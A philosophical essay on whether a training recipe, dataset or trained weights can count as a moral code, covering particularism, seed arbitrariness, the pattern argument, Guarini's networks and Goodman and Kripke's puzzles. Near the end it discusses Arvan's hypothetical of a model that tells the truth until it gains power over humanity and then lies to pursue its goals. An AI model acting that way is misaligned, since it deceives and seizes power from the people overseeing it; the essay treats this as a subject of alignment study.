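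A code should determine every verdict. In Holton's version of this requirement, the principles and a full non-moral description of an act together entail a verdict if and only if that verdict is true. The code must therefore give an answer in every case, and the answer must be right. A training recipe can give an answer in every case, but being a recipe doesn't make its answers right. Just as a cruel legal code is still a code, a developer could write a moral code in the recipe sense without codifying morality.

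A code should also state what makes acts right or wrong. According to Väyrynen's *Reasons and Moral Principles*, a principle that does this must support claims about what would be wrong if somebody did it, which a mere summary of past verdicts cannot do. It also must not refer essentially to particular people, times or places, since hitting someone is just as wrong on a Friday night as on a Sunday morning. Väyrynen adds that irrelevant information can destroy an explanation, so a principle should mention only features that bear fairly directly on the verdict.

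People want to know what to do before they act, so a code should be usable before anyone knows the verdict. Väyrynen counts a principle as a valuable guide if conscientious people more reliably act well with it than without it. "Do whatever you will later judge to have been right" fails this test, though it may be good advice in some sense.

Finally, a code should give people grounds for criticism. According to Seo and Thorson, a falling rock behaves according to rules but doesn't follow them. A person who follows a rule can get it wrong, as when a diner miscalculates a tip, and other people can point out the mistake. Seo and Thorson also retell a story by the playwright Jean Kerr, who gave her three boys a list of rules before a dinner party and then found they had eaten the daisies on the table. None of the rules mentioned daisies, but Kerr could still complain because her rules had a purpose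 that she expected the boys to understand.

### Supervenience functions

Philosophers had already considered a statement that determines every moral verdict and explains none of them. Most philosophers accept that the moral supervenes on the non-moral, which means that two acts cannot differ morally unless they, or the worlds around them, differ in some other way. So if N₁ is a complete non-moral description of a right act and its world, any act that fits N₁ must also be right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* shows how to combine such conditionals for every possible right act into one gigantic statement: if an act fits N₁ or N₂ or N₃, and so on, it is right.

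This supervenience function has no exceptions, and it is necessarily true if there are moral facts at all. But it is in effect the table of descriptions and verdicts that both sides refuse to count as a principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Margaret Little, Dancy, and Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, also criticizes such a function for being a huge list of alternatives. Leibowitz (2008), in *A Defense of a Particularist Research Program*, gives a similar but shorter example. If Group-R is the set of all morally right acts, then an act is right if and only if it belongs to Group-R, which is true but uninteresting.

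McKeever and Ridge, who are generalists, think we can do better. People know that some moral verdicts are correct, and they can take in only so many facts, so it should be possible to list the facts that support such a verdict. If we add that no other moral reasons are present, we get an exceptionless principle. To allow for holism about reasons, we also have to add that nothing in the situation stops the listed facts from supporting the verdict. Leibowitz suspects that the result adds little to supervenience.

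The weights of a trained network improve on a supervenience function in two ways. First, a network the size of Open-1B has to treat many inputs alike, because its 1.61 billion weights are far too few to store a separate verdict for each of 10⁴⁷ inputs. Second, anyone can run the weights on a case nobody has considered, whereas one would already need to know the right answer to fill in the supervenience function for that case.

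But a compressed table need not explain anything. The network computes its verdict on the stolen book from a vast number of weights, and nothing marks which ones concern ownership. Hatta remarks that nobody can audit a trillion-parameter model by reading it. The weights also lack the supervenience function's one clear merit, truth. If researchers found a short statement that accurately described a network's verdicts on borrowed books, that statement might be a principle. The weights would be evidence for it, much as a judge's decisions are evidence of the judge's principles.

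### Four candidates

A defender of the recipe view could mean that the moral code is the dataset alone, the recipe without its seed, the recipe with its seed, or the finished weights. All four are finite, but they differ in which of the other requirements they meet.

| Candidate | Determines every verdict? | States what makes acts right? | Usable beforehand? | Gives grounds for criticism? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
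| Dataset alone | No | Only where labels come with reasons | By analogy with past cases | Yes, by comparing cases |
| Recipe without a seed | Only where all seeds agree | Only in any written guidance it includes | After many training runs | Can expose a verdict as a fluke |
| Recipe with a seed | Yes, if the arithmetic is fixed | Only in any written guidance it includes | After one training run | Of the developers' choices and the run |
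| Finished weights | Yes, if hardware and software are fixed | No | Yes, and quickly | Only by judging the outputs |

The dataset is the easiest part of the training recipe to argue with. You can point to a labelled case and complain that the network treated yours differently, or you can dispute the label. But as the borrowed books example showed, the labelled cases don't settle new ones. Which cases the developers collected is also partly luck. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) notes that applying the same procedure to another sample from the same source produces a different model that is, in principle, equally valid.

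Without a seed, the recipe gives a probability distribution over functions. For a case *x*, let *p*(*x*) be the probability that a network trained with a random seed judges *x* wrong. If *p*(*x*) is 0 or 1, the recipe settles the case. If it is 0.6, the recipe settles only the odds. Two independent training runs agree about *x* with probability

*p*(*x*)² + (1 − *p*(*x*))²,

which is 0.52 when *p*(*x*) is 0.6, barely better than the 0.5 for an even split. A strict codification would need *p*(*x*) to be 0 or 1 for every case, and no amount of held-out accuracy shows that it is.

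Adding the seed removes the probabilities, and this version has the best claim to meet the strict definition. It is a slow guide, though, because there is generally no known shortcut for finding out what a recipe implies about a new case, and Donaghy and colleagues needed about a month on 48 GPUs to run theirs. It is also a weak basis for criticism, because whatever an exact run produces is by definition what the recipe requires, so the network cannot misapply it. An outsider with the hash can show that a company did not train its model as it claimed, which would be valuable if the company had used undisclosed data. But if the run was faithful and the verdict is appalling, the recipe as a whole gives no grounds for calling the verdict a mistake. Those grounds have to come from a part of the recipe that people can understand and dispute, such as a label or a sentence in a model spec, or from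 outside the recipe.

The finished weights are the most convenient, because running them produces a verdict in seconds, but they are the furthest from anything people chose for a reason. Hatta compares the problem with ordinary software, where programmers can read the source code and compile it into the object code the computer runs. An outsider who has only the weights cannot even check whether they came from the procedure the developer described.

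None of the four is a code in the full sense philosophers wanted, and the ones that yield a verdict on every question do not include reasons for their verdicts. If "code" means only a finite text that yields verdicts, the recipe view is correct, but it then conflicts with little of what McDowell cared about.

### Principled particularism

A defender of the recipe might reply that nobody needs a single text that does all of these jobs. Each verdict could have its own justification even if no code justifies them all. Holton's principled particularism makes room for this possibility. He distinguishes two claims:

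- A: there is a finite set of true moral principles that, with the non-moral facts, entails every true verdict.
- B: for every true verdict, there is some finite set of true moral principles that, with the non-moral facts, entails it.

B can be true when A is false, just as everyone can have a mother without one woman being everyone's mother. Holton rejects A and accepts B. He compares ethics with arithmetic, where Gödel proved that no finite set of axioms entails all the truths. People do not conclude from this that arithmetic is arbitrary or that nobody can learn it.

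B faces a difficulty of its own. Suppose you argue that one shouldn't kill, that this act is a killing, and that one therefore shouldn't do it. Then you learn that the act was in self-defence, and the conclusion no longer holds. But in deductive logic, adding a premise can't make a valid argument invalid, so it seems that the original argument wasn't valid. Holton's solution is to add the premise that no further true principles and facts override the ones in the argument, which he calls "That's it". He adds the same condition to the principle against killing. With these additions, the argument is still valid when the killing was in self-defence, but its "That's it" premise is false.

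This also means that someone could override any argument by taking a better one and inserting an irrelevant truth, such as that grass is green. To prevent this, Holton requires a moral principle to contain nothing unnecessary, and says that principles need some such restriction anyway if they are to explain verdicts. A training recipe does badly by this standard because it is full of details, such as the seed and the rounding rules, that the clerk needs to reach the verdict but that are irrelevant to the act.

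Principled particularism also implies that a trained network will make a kind of error that Holton's principles avoid. When some further consideration matters, the "That's it" premise is false and the argument establishes nothing, so a good set of principles is incomplete but leads to no false verdicts. A network that cannot abstain gives a verdict on every case. If no finite text entails all the true verdicts, such a network must get some cases wrong over an unlimited range of them.

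Holton distinguishes using principles to discover what is right from using them to justify a verdict. He thinks they help little with discovery, because nobody knows in advance which set to start from, but a great deal with justification. A trained network has the opposite strengths, since it produces verdicts readily but does not justify them. The two could be combined, so that the network produces the verdict that the book should go back to the library and a person finds the principle about ownership that supports it. On Holton's account, courts do something similar. A judgment rests on stated principles and an implicit "That's it", meaning that nothing else is relevant, and a later court can rule differently by pointing to a further relevant fact.

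### The seed-swap objection

Suppose a company trains two networks with the same recipe but different seeds. Both are equally accurate on held-out cases, pass every stress test the developers wrote and comply with the model spec as far as anyone can tell. The company would be happy to release either. The first would send the stolen book back to the library, and the second would send it to the friend. The company releases the second because that run finished earlier.

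No moral code decided what should happen to the book. The developers endorsed the data, the tests and the spec, but these were the same for both networks. Only the seed differed, and nobody endorsed seed 2 as a reason to give the book to the friend. Väyrynen rules out principles that refer to particular times because they make moral distinctions on arbitrary grounds. The seed is even more arbitrary, because it isn't a feature of the act, as the day of the week would be.

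Researchers who study predictions about people have reached similar conclusions. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) compares some predictions to a coin flip whose result depends on the seed that happened to be used, and notes that this arbitrariness stays hidden when researchers evaluate only one model. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) likewise describes the developer as making a coin flip that stays embedded in the model. For medical models, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) argues that choosing one of several equally good models as the "best" undermines the justification for its predictions. It also asks how patients could give informed consent to decisions whose rationale varies unpredictably between valid models.

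If the developers look at both verdicts on the stolen book and pick seed 1 because it gives the right one, they have used moral judgment to choose the code, and they knew the right verdict before they had the code. They have also checked only one case, and seed 1 may do worse on another.

The objection applies only where different seeds lead to different verdicts. If every seed led to the same verdict in nearly all cases, the recipe without a seed would be close to a code in the strict sense. But removing the seed would not be enough to answer the underlying complaint. A developer could always start from the same fixed weights, and nobody would have endorsed the choice of those weights as a moral reason.

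### Tie-breaks, averages and stated tests

Law also contains arbitrary elements, and we still call it a code. Somebody had to decide which side of the road to drive on, and officials in some places settle tied elections by drawing lots. Samaha (2010), in *On Law's Tiebreakers*, even considers law and adjudication as one large tiebreaker for the rest of social life. Samaha weighs random variables and morally relevant ones, among other options, for breaking ties. If law can legitimately include a lottery, perhaps a moral code can legitimately include a random seed.

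But the tiebreakers in Samaha's analysis apply only after a higher-ranking rule has failed to settle the matter. Officials count the votes, find a tie, and then draw lots under a procedure that everyone already knew about. The seed, by contrast, affects training from the first step, and nobody can reliably tell from a single network which verdicts depended on it. More importantly, the case of the stolen book is not a tie. If the library has the better claim, a verdict for the friend is an error, and the seed is only part of the cause. The comparison with law works best where morality permits either answer, and someone would first have to show that it does in a given case.

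The harm from an arbitrary verdict also depends on how widely it applies. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* cites an argument that isolated arbitrary decisions are not wrong in themselves unless some other right requires a reason. *Systemizing Multiplicity* considers arbitrariness a significant concern when people have no equivalent opportunity elsewhere. A single language model may answer the same moral question for millions of users, so one accident of training can affect them all in the same way.

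A more promising reply is that the developers can train many networks with different seeds and take a majority vote. If *p*(*x*), the probability that a single network judges the act wrong, is 0.6, then a majority of 101 networks judges it wrong with a probability of about 0.98. As the number of networks grows, the influence of any particular seed disappears and the verdict depends only on whether *p*(*x*) is above or below one half, so the recipe gives definite answers without a specified seed.

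Majority voting works poorly when the networks are almost evenly split. If *p*(*x*) is 0.51, a majority of 101 networks classifies the act as wrong with a probability of only about 0.58. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) proposes an ensemble that abstains when its members are too inconsistent. The remaining predictions are more consistent by construction, but the ensemble no longer gives a verdict in every case. Voting also preserves tendencies that come from the rest of the recipe. If the architecture makes 90% of networks favour the friend, the vote will favour the friend almost every time, although nobody endorsed that tendency either.

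The developers could instead choose among equally good networks by a stated test. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* finds that it works well to give each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the similarly accurate models assigns. Disparate-impact law is the American doctrine on practices that burden some groups more than others. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) describes a proposed reading of it that would require a company to search among equally accurate models for a less discriminatory one. Tests like these answer the seed-swap objection because people can state them in advance, defend them and criticize decisions that violate them.

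But they answer it by supplying a principle. Giving prisoners the benefit of the doubt is a moral view, and it works because everyone knows which direction is lenient. With the stolen book, leniency to the friend hurts the library, so the developers would need a test that ranks the two claims. Other cases would need further tests, and if the developers ever had enough tests to settle every case, the tests would serve as the moral code that McDowell thinks nobody can write.

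In practice the process might not have to go very far. The same study of prisoners derives a minimum for how much a set of models must agree, and finds that similarly accurate models can agree substantially more than that. This is encouraging for predictions of reoffending, where new cases resemble the old ones. On moral cases unlike anything in the training data, agreement would depend much more on whether the training examples contain a pattern that different networks all learn.

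## The view that examples carry a pattern the learner picks up

Children learn the word "right" from a limited number of cases and then apply it to new ones. Some philosophers think this would be impossible unless right acts had something in common that children could pick up. If so, a network trained on enough moral examples might pick up the same thing, and someone could in principle write it down.

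### The pattern argument

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith used this idea against particularism in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). One of their examples shows how much moral verdicts depend on descriptive facts, which are facts stated without moral words. You hear that somebody broke a promise, and you think it was wrong. You then learn that breaking it was necessary to save a life, and you decide it was right. Later you learn that many more people died as a result, and you go back to your first verdict.

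Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out their argument in order to criticize it. It goes roughly like this:

1. People are finite, so they learn "right" from finitely many examples.
2. After enough examples, they can apply the word correctly to new acts.
3. They cannot be consulting a memorized list, because the new acts were not on it.
4. The best explanation is that right acts have something in common, which people latched on to as they learned.
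5. Moral words apply to acts because of what the acts are like in non-moral respects, so this common feature must be a descriptive one.

If the argument works, there is a true principle connecting the descriptive feature with rightness, even if nobody can state it. Jackson, Pettit and Smith allow that the feature may be enormously complex, and that it may be a disjunction, of the form "A or B or C". Wittgenstein had said that games have only a family resemblance. One game shares a feature with a second, which shares a different feature with a third, and no feature belongs to them all. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that all games still share a disjunctive feature, that of having at least one of these features.

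Some disjunctions are trivial, as Tsu points out. Chess, tennis, poker and tag all have the feature of being chess, tennis, poker or tag, but this doesn't help us decide whether hopscotch is a game. A disjunction is useful only if it also covers cases beyond those used to draw it up.

But a short rule can cover cases that have no single feature in common. Suppose an act is wrong whenever at least two of these are true: it breaks a promise, it causes harm, it benefits only the person who does it. One wrong act might break a promise and cause harm, another might break a promise and benefit only the person who does it, and a third might cause harm and benefit only that person. None of these features is common to all three acts, yet the rule takes one sentence and settles every case. Particularists therefore need to show more than that wrong acts have no single feature in common.

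Jackson, Pettit and Smith's second argument concerns consistency. We ask people who defend abortion why they oppose infanticide, and people who call contraception unnatural why they do not object to spectacles. These challenges assume that a difference in verdict requires a difference between the acts. If right acts had nothing descriptive in common, it would be incredible that we apply one word to them so consistently.

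Tsu answers with the example of jade, a word people consistently use for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in structure and chemistry. Whether the two are similar depends on the measure of similarity, and Jackson, Pettit and Smith do not supply one. But jade is a poor example for an opponent of codification, because "jadeite or nephrite" is a short description that correctly classifies stones nobody has dug up yet. Tsu considers such a disjunction trivial, like saying that killing and stealing share the feature of being either killing or stealing. Yet a complete list of wrongs, each described in non-moral terms and without exceptions, would settle moral verdicts, even if it explained little. Tsu's point about measuring similarity is stronger, and it applies to machines because learners that measure similarity differently will extend the same examples in different ways.

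### Shapelessness

Philosophers call the opposing view shapelessness. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, defines it as the claim that the things an evaluative term applies to are not united by any real similarity that one could understand without evaluative concepts. The idea comes from McDowell, who accepts that the moral supervenes on the non-moral but argues that someone limited to non-moral vocabulary might still be unable to group together exactly the acts that competent people call kind.

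On this view, the acts may belong together because of how people respond to them. Tsu gives the example of a senior adult who puts on colourful costumes and dances for his aged parents, which people in Chinese society would recognize as filial piety. An outsider might notice what several of these performances have in common without knowing why they count as piety, and would presumably not recognize piety in an act that looked quite different.

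Shapelessness and uncodifiability are different claims. If right acts share no descriptive pattern, no code written in descriptive terms can capture them. But they might share a pattern too complex for anyone to put into words. Väyrynen explains that this would not make them shapeless, because shapelessness is a claim about what is possible in principle. The pattern argument could therefore refute shapelessness without producing a code. Dancy denies that his particularism should be understood as a claim about shapelessness.

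Shapelessness has little positive support. Väyrynen finds no direct argument for it in the literature. McDowell claimed only to remove a prejudice against it, and the strongest conclusion Väyrynen has seen anyone explicitly defend is that it may be true for all we know. Shapelessness may also not be unique to morality. Pains, for example, may have nothing in common that we could describe without psychological terms, since different physical states could play the same role in different creatures. Few people would conclude from this that science cannot study pain.

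Väyrynen also distinguishes what a moral word means from what it applies to. People who understand the word "right" can still be mistaken about which acts are right. This is a problem for the second step of the pattern argument, which assumes that people apply the word correctly to new acts. Fluent use of "right" is good evidence of a pattern in how people use the word, which is different from a pattern among the acts that are right.

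### Other accounts of learning

Critics of the pattern argument say that people can apply a concept to new cases without grasping anything common to all the old ones. Dancy appeals to Eleanor Rosch's psychological research, which found that people recognize robins as birds faster than they recognize penguins as birds. This suggests that they have learned a prototype of a bird instead of a feature that every bird has. John Horty's work on default reasoning supports another account, in which learning a concept means learning generalizations that have exceptions. If you hear that Tweety is a bird, you infer that Tweety flies, and you withdraw the inference when you hear that Tweety is a penguin. Tsu argues that Jackson, Pettit and Smith cannot adopt this account by saying that their common feature has exceptions, because a feature that some birds lack is not common to all birds.

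Prototypes explain the difference in response times, which the pattern argument does not. But neither account rules out a code. A programmer could store a prototype as a list of typical features, give each feature a weight, and classify anything with a high enough total as a bird. Logicians have also written formal systems for reasoning with defaults. So a finite statement might still capture what people learn, even if the examples share no common feature.

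Dancy's encyclopedia entry on particularism gives an account that is harder to turn into a program. He suggests that an experienced moral judge knows a range of ways in which a feature such as cruelty can matter, and that this range has no core. He compares this to knowing the word "and", which we use in "two and two make four", "the smoke rose higher and higher", and "And what do you think you are doing?", said to a child out of bed at night. Competent speakers handle all of these without deriving them from a central meaning. In the same way, Dancy thinks, a moral judge learns from past cases what to look out for. A feature that mattered before might well matter here, but the judge should not conclude that it must.

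The comparison with "and" supports Dancy less than it once did. Language models use the word correctly in all these ways, and they learned to do so from a finite body of text by a mechanical procedure. A finite formula can evidently reproduce a varied set of uses that has no core. Dancy may still be right that no useful principle describes what a speaker knows, since nobody can extract a theory of "and" from the models' weights.

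Jay Garfield objects to the pattern argument because, if the common feature is as complex as Jackson, Pettit and Smith allow, it is hard to see how people with limited minds could learn it. If it is short and clear enough to learn, somebody should have stated it, but nobody has convincingly stated even what all games have in common. Jackson, Pettit and Smith could answer that people pick up patterns they cannot articulate, but Tsu replies that they would then need to explain how.

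Trained networks provide at least part of such an account, since gradient descent can fit a very complicated function, such as Delphi's, even when no one can state it. This largely answers Garfield, but the same networks reveal a gap elsewhere in the argument.

### One set of examples, several patterns

The gap is between saying that a successful learner has picked up some pattern and saying that it has picked up the pattern in the examples. We can see this gap if we treat the story of the broken promise as a tiny training set. Suppose one learner adopts a balance rule, which lets you break a promise if doing so prevents more deaths than it causes. Another adopts a no-deaths rule, which lets you break a promise if doing so prevents a death and causes none.

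| Effect of breaking the promise | Label | Balance rule | No-deaths rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lives affected | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Saves one life | Right | Right | Right |
| Saves one life, costs ten | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Saves ten lives, costs one | None | Right | Wrong |

Both learners get every labelled case right, and each has a descriptive pattern that it can apply to new acts, as the pattern argument requires. But they disagree about sacrificing one life to save ten. Since they learned from the same examples, the explanation of why only one has the balance rule must involve the learners themselves. To show that learners pick up one particular pattern, and not just some pattern, the argument needs the added premise that their inductive bias leads them from these examples to that rule.

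Moral education involves far more than three examples, and a single labelled case of one life against ten would separate these rules. But a large training set can still fail to separate other pairs of rules, as the divergence among the 100 copies of BERT showed.

A better answer is that human learners share their biases, so nearly all of them end up with the same rule. This would repair the argument, and it is a natural explanation of why people independently agree about new cases when they do. But it changes the conclusion, because part of the pattern now comes from the learners. That is fairly close to McDowell's view that what unites kind acts may lie in our responses to them. If learners supply part of the pattern, a network with different biases could be trained on every example a child ever saw and still judge new cases differently. People also disagree about some questions, such as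 whether one may sacrifice one person for ten, and there a shared bias has no agreement to explain.

A defender could also argue for the weaker conclusion that each competent person has some finite pattern of their own. This is probably true if a person's verdicts depend on a finite brain. But then the pattern is a code only in the sense that a complete brain scan is one, and people with different patterns would have different codes.

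None of this shows that shapelessness is true. A network that receives only non-moral descriptions and returns verdicts computes a descriptive pattern, whatever its biases. If it agreed with a competent moral judge about every possible case, that judge's verdicts would have a descriptive shape too. Accuracy on held-out cases cannot establish agreement about every possible case, and the descriptions people write for such networks often already contain moral words.

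### Guarini's networks

Dancy suggested in 1999 that neural networks might show how people learn right from wrong without principles. Part of his case was that two networks can be equally competent with different weights, so no one arrangement of weights seems to represent the concept. The philosopher Nancy Salay replied that the same content can have several representations, just as a telephone number can be written in binary or Roman numerals. Her reply holds when the networks compute the same function, but equally accurate networks may compute different functions.

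Salay also argued that if right acts had no pattern, a network trained on them would never converge. This seems too strong, because a large enough network can memorize arbitrary labels.

Marcello Guarini tested Dancy's suggestion on actual neural networks, starting with a 2006 paper. The later version, the Moral Case Classifier, is tiny by current standards, with 8 input units, 24 hidden units and one output unit. It takes in a case one phrase at a time, such as "Jill", then "kills". After each phrase, it copies its hidden unit values to 24 context units, which feed into the next step and act as a short-term memory. In every case, Jack or Jill either kills the other or allows the other to die. Guarini built the cases from these two actions, six motives and eight consequences. He trained the network to output 1 for permissible acts and −1 for impermissible ones. Training worked far better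 when he supplied verdicts while the case was still unfolding, and some networks could not learn the task from final verdicts alone.

Guarini trained a network on 59 cases and tested it on 267. Some of them resemble an example by Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which kidnappers connect you to a violinist who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Thomson compared disconnecting yourself with ending a pregnancy that resulted from rape. Guarini labeled it permissible to allow someone to die to free yourself from an imposed burden, but impermissible to kill for that purpose. The training set contained four cases of each kind, and the network's classifications matched Guarini's labels on all 33 test cases of each kind.

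Guarini tested simplified cases to find out what each feature contributed. The network classified "Jill kills Jack", with no motive or consequence, as "impermissible". He then replaced the verb with an input the network had never received, so that Jill did something unspecified to Jack and gained freedom from an imposed burden. The network classified this case as "permissible". Guarini inferred that killing counts against an act, that freedom counts in its favour, and that killing outweighs freedom.

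A strict holist could reply that killing-for-freedom, as an indivisible whole, counts against the act. Guarini answers with evidence from the network's 24 hidden units, whose values place each case at a point in a 24-dimensional space. The direction in which the cases varied most separated the permissible from the impermissible. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocents generally moved a case towards the impermissible end, while self-defence, freedom from a burden and relief of extreme suffering moved it the other way. Guarini also measured how far a case of killing for freedom lay from the centre of each group, adjusting for the group's spread. It lay closer to the permissible group, even though the network classified it as impermissible. This is hard to explain if the parts of a case contribute nothing separately. Nobody had labelled any cases as similar, so the arrangement was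 a by-product of learning to classify them.

### What the networks show about Dancy's view

Guarini takes a position between Dancy and the generalists. He agrees with Dancy that people need no exceptionless rule to classify cases, and that how much one feature matters can depend on others. But he thinks his network is best understood through contributory standards, which are principles under which a feature counts for or against an act, but not by a fixed amount. In *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (2013), he describes these standards as implicit reasons that a separate process might use, because the network cannot offer reasons to itself or anyone else.

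He also argues that the most extreme holism makes learning impossible. If a feature had no general tendency to count for or against an action, a learner would have to store every verdict separately and would have nothing to apply to a new case. Dancy's more moderate holism avoids this by giving features default tendencies that other features can reverse or cancel. Guarini's 2010 paper, *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, also questions whether Dancy can explain why some moral analogies are closer than others.

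Guarini illustrates this with a large man stuck in the only exit of a cave. The people behind him can get out only by killing him. In a second version they need only wound him gravely, and in a third they need only ask him to exert himself a little. Even if all three acts are permissible, killing him is morally more like wounding him than like asking him to move. Guarini explains this by saying that the killing still counts against the act, though the lives saved outweigh it.

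That seems right about the cave, but in Dancy's stolen book case the borrowing appears to give no reason at all. Guarini can allow for this, because his standards permit a list of conditions under which a feature stops counting as a reason, as long as the list is surveyable, meaning short enough to use as a premise in practical reasoning. Whether the list for borrowed books is surveyable is the old question of whether the amendments to the rule ever end, and it can't be settled using a network with two characters and fourteen motives and consequences.

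Underspecification is another problem for the inference from the network to the examples. Suppose a simple model adds up a number for each feature and permits an act if the total is positive. Let killing be −1, allowing to die +1, and freedom from a burden +0.5. Killing for freedom then scores −0.5 and allowing a death for freedom scores 1.5, which agrees with Guarini's labels. If freedom is −0.5 instead, the scores are −1.5 and 0.5, which also agree with the labels. But if a case mentions freedom and neither killing nor allowing to die, the first version permits the act and the second forbids it. The eight training cases about freedom therefore do not determine whether freedom counts for or against an act.

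The other 51 training cases may well have settled the matter. Retraining the network with many seeds and repeating the test with the missing verb would show whether they did. If freedom counted in favour every time, that standard would be a result of the whole training recipe, and if it varied, the standard would be specific to a particular network. Even within one network, the answer depends on which layer one examines. Guarini's explanation is that freedom outweighs killing in the hidden units, while killing outweighs freedom at the output.

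The test cases also recombine phrases from the training set, so apart from the missing verb they are not very novel. Guarini discusses a harder kind of novelty. Descriptions of rape and enslavement might share no phrase, but someone who learns the concept of autonomy can see both as violations of it. His network cannot do this, and he only roughly sketches how a second system might extract such features and pass them on. Somebody also had to describe the existing cases in terms such as "innocents" and "imposed burden", which already involve some moral judgment.

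Guarini takes seriously a possibility that neither generalists nor particularists had considered much. Moral features may have strong tendencies that mathematics can describe and that learners need, even though no manageable list in ordinary language covers the exceptions. He does not claim that this is true of morality, or even of his own network. If it were true, generalists would be right that moral learning depends on regularities, and particularists would be right that nobody can state those regularities as a usable set of principles. But the mathematics would describe what one learner had picked up, and a second learner given the same examples might need a different description.

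## The view that no finite evidence settles what was learned

Different learners may pick up different patterns from the same examples, and two philosophical puzzles suggest that no amount of evidence could show which pattern a given learner has picked up. A network might answer a million moral questions well and still have learned a pattern that goes badly wrong on the next one. The philosopher Marcus Arvan concludes that nobody can reliably align language models with human values. McDowell drew a much less alarming conclusion from one of the same puzzles.

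### Grue

Nelson Goodman set out the first puzzle in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before 2030, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is green, and it is also grue because someone examined it before 2030. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first implies that an emerald first dug up in 2031 will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue.

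Goodman argued that "grue" can't be dismissed as a cheat just because its definition mentions a date, since whether a definition needs a date depends on which words we start with. He added the word "bleen", which applies to blue things first examined before 2030 and to green things not examined before then. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a date to define "green", which they would call "grue if first examined before 2030, and otherwise bleen".

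Goodman's puzzle shows that evidence supports a generalization only if we already favour some ways of classifying things over others, and that logic alone doesn't tell us which to favour. Goodman did not doubt that the next emerald will be green. His answer was that "green" has a better record, since people have used it in many successful predictions.

A neural network's architecture partly settles the choice of language, because it makes some functions easier to express than others. Which of two rival generalizations the network will favour then depends on its inductive bias. Researchers can measure that bias, but the measurement doesn't establish whether the favoured generalization is the right one.

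### Quus

Saul Kripke published the second puzzle in 1982, as an interpretation of Wittgenstein. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply it to language models. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic then asks how you know that by "plus" you always meant addition, and not a function that Kripke calls quus:

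*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

If you meant quus, you should have answered 5. Every sum you have done fits both addition and quus. You could say that you were following a more basic rule, such as counting two heaps together, but you have only counted finitely many heaps, so the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. You could also say that you are disposed to answer 125. Kripke replies that a disposition determines what you will say, not what you ought to say, and that people are also disposed to make mistakes.

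Goodman's puzzle is about which prediction the evidence supports. Kripke's sceptic goes further and denies that any fact about you, whether in your past behaviour or your mind, makes 125 the correct answer to 68 + 57.

In a trained network, by contrast, the weights, hardware and software together determine the output for 68 + 57, and anyone can run the network to find out. So there is a fact about what function it learned, even if no finite list of outputs reveals the whole function. But the weights do not determine whether an output of 5 would be a mistake. Kripke similarly argued that whether a calculating machine is malfunctioning depends on what its designer meant it to compute. Likewise, giving the stolen book to the friend is an error only by a standard outside the network.

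Barman and colleagues also report that models trained on addition are nearly perfect on numbers of the lengths they trained on, but their accuracy collapses on longer ones. Six remedies from earlier research often extended the range, but none removed the collapse. This is a real failure to generalize, but the sceptic's problem would remain even if a network added correctly at every length anyone tried.

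Further assumptions can rule out rivals like quus. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (2025) identifies symmetries under which a function's results on short lists determine its results on longer ones. Suppose a function reverses every list of two items, and deleting an item before applying the function always gives the same result as deleting it afterwards. Then it must turn the list 1, 2, 3 into 3, 2, 1, because only that order leaves a correctly reversed pair whichever item we delete. But the sceptic will ask what justifies assuming the symmetry.

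### Arvan's argument

Arvan applied puzzles of this kind to language models in a paper in *AI & Society*, and summarized the argument for general readers in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. People can give a model any prompt they can think of, in any number of situations, so the number of functions it might have learned is effectively infinite. Researchers can observe only a tiny part of its behaviour. In particular, no language model has ever had power over humanity, so no test has shown what one would do with it.

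Arvan compares the function "tell humans the truth" with one that tells the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then lies to achieve its goals. All the evidence from before that date fits both functions. Any aligned function has infinitely many misaligned rivals like this, each with a different date or trigger. Arvan thinks examining the inside of the network does not help, because researchers have to interpret what they find using observations that are also finite. Arvan concludes in the journal paper that misalignment is vastly more probable than alignment, whatever the evidence.

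The date in the example has passed and no model took power, which rules out that rival. But anyone can write a new one with a later date.

Arvan is right that finite testing cannot guarantee that an AI will behave well in every future situation, but it cannot guarantee this for bridges or people either. Arvan partly accepts the comparison with people, and recommends controlling AI as we control one another, through police, military and social practices that deter and correct bad behaviour. However, our evidence that deterrence works is also finite. A system that will respond to deterrents only until 2036 would have the same record so far as one that will always respond to them. If this possibility makes testing worthless, it makes policing worthless too. So if we can reasonably rely on policing, finite evidence must sometimes be good enough.

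### Why nobody can certify every answer

The part of Arvan's argument that survives this objection has a mathematical counterpart in Agarwal's *No Certificate for Alignment* (2026). Ideally, a procedure for checking whether a system is aligned would be sound (it never passes a misaligned system), complete (it never fails an aligned one) and tractable (its running time stays manageable as systems grow). Agarwal proves, under standard assumptions, that no procedure can be all three when the system has to behave well on an unlimited range of inputs. Any two are possible together. For example, a procedure that passes every system is complete and tractable.

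Agarwal's example is a system that reads a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold θ. The system counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the range, so θ must be at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but only tests between those two values can tell them apart. Any *n* tests leave an untested gap at least 1/(*n* + 1) wide, and the line between aligned and misaligned systems might fall inside it.

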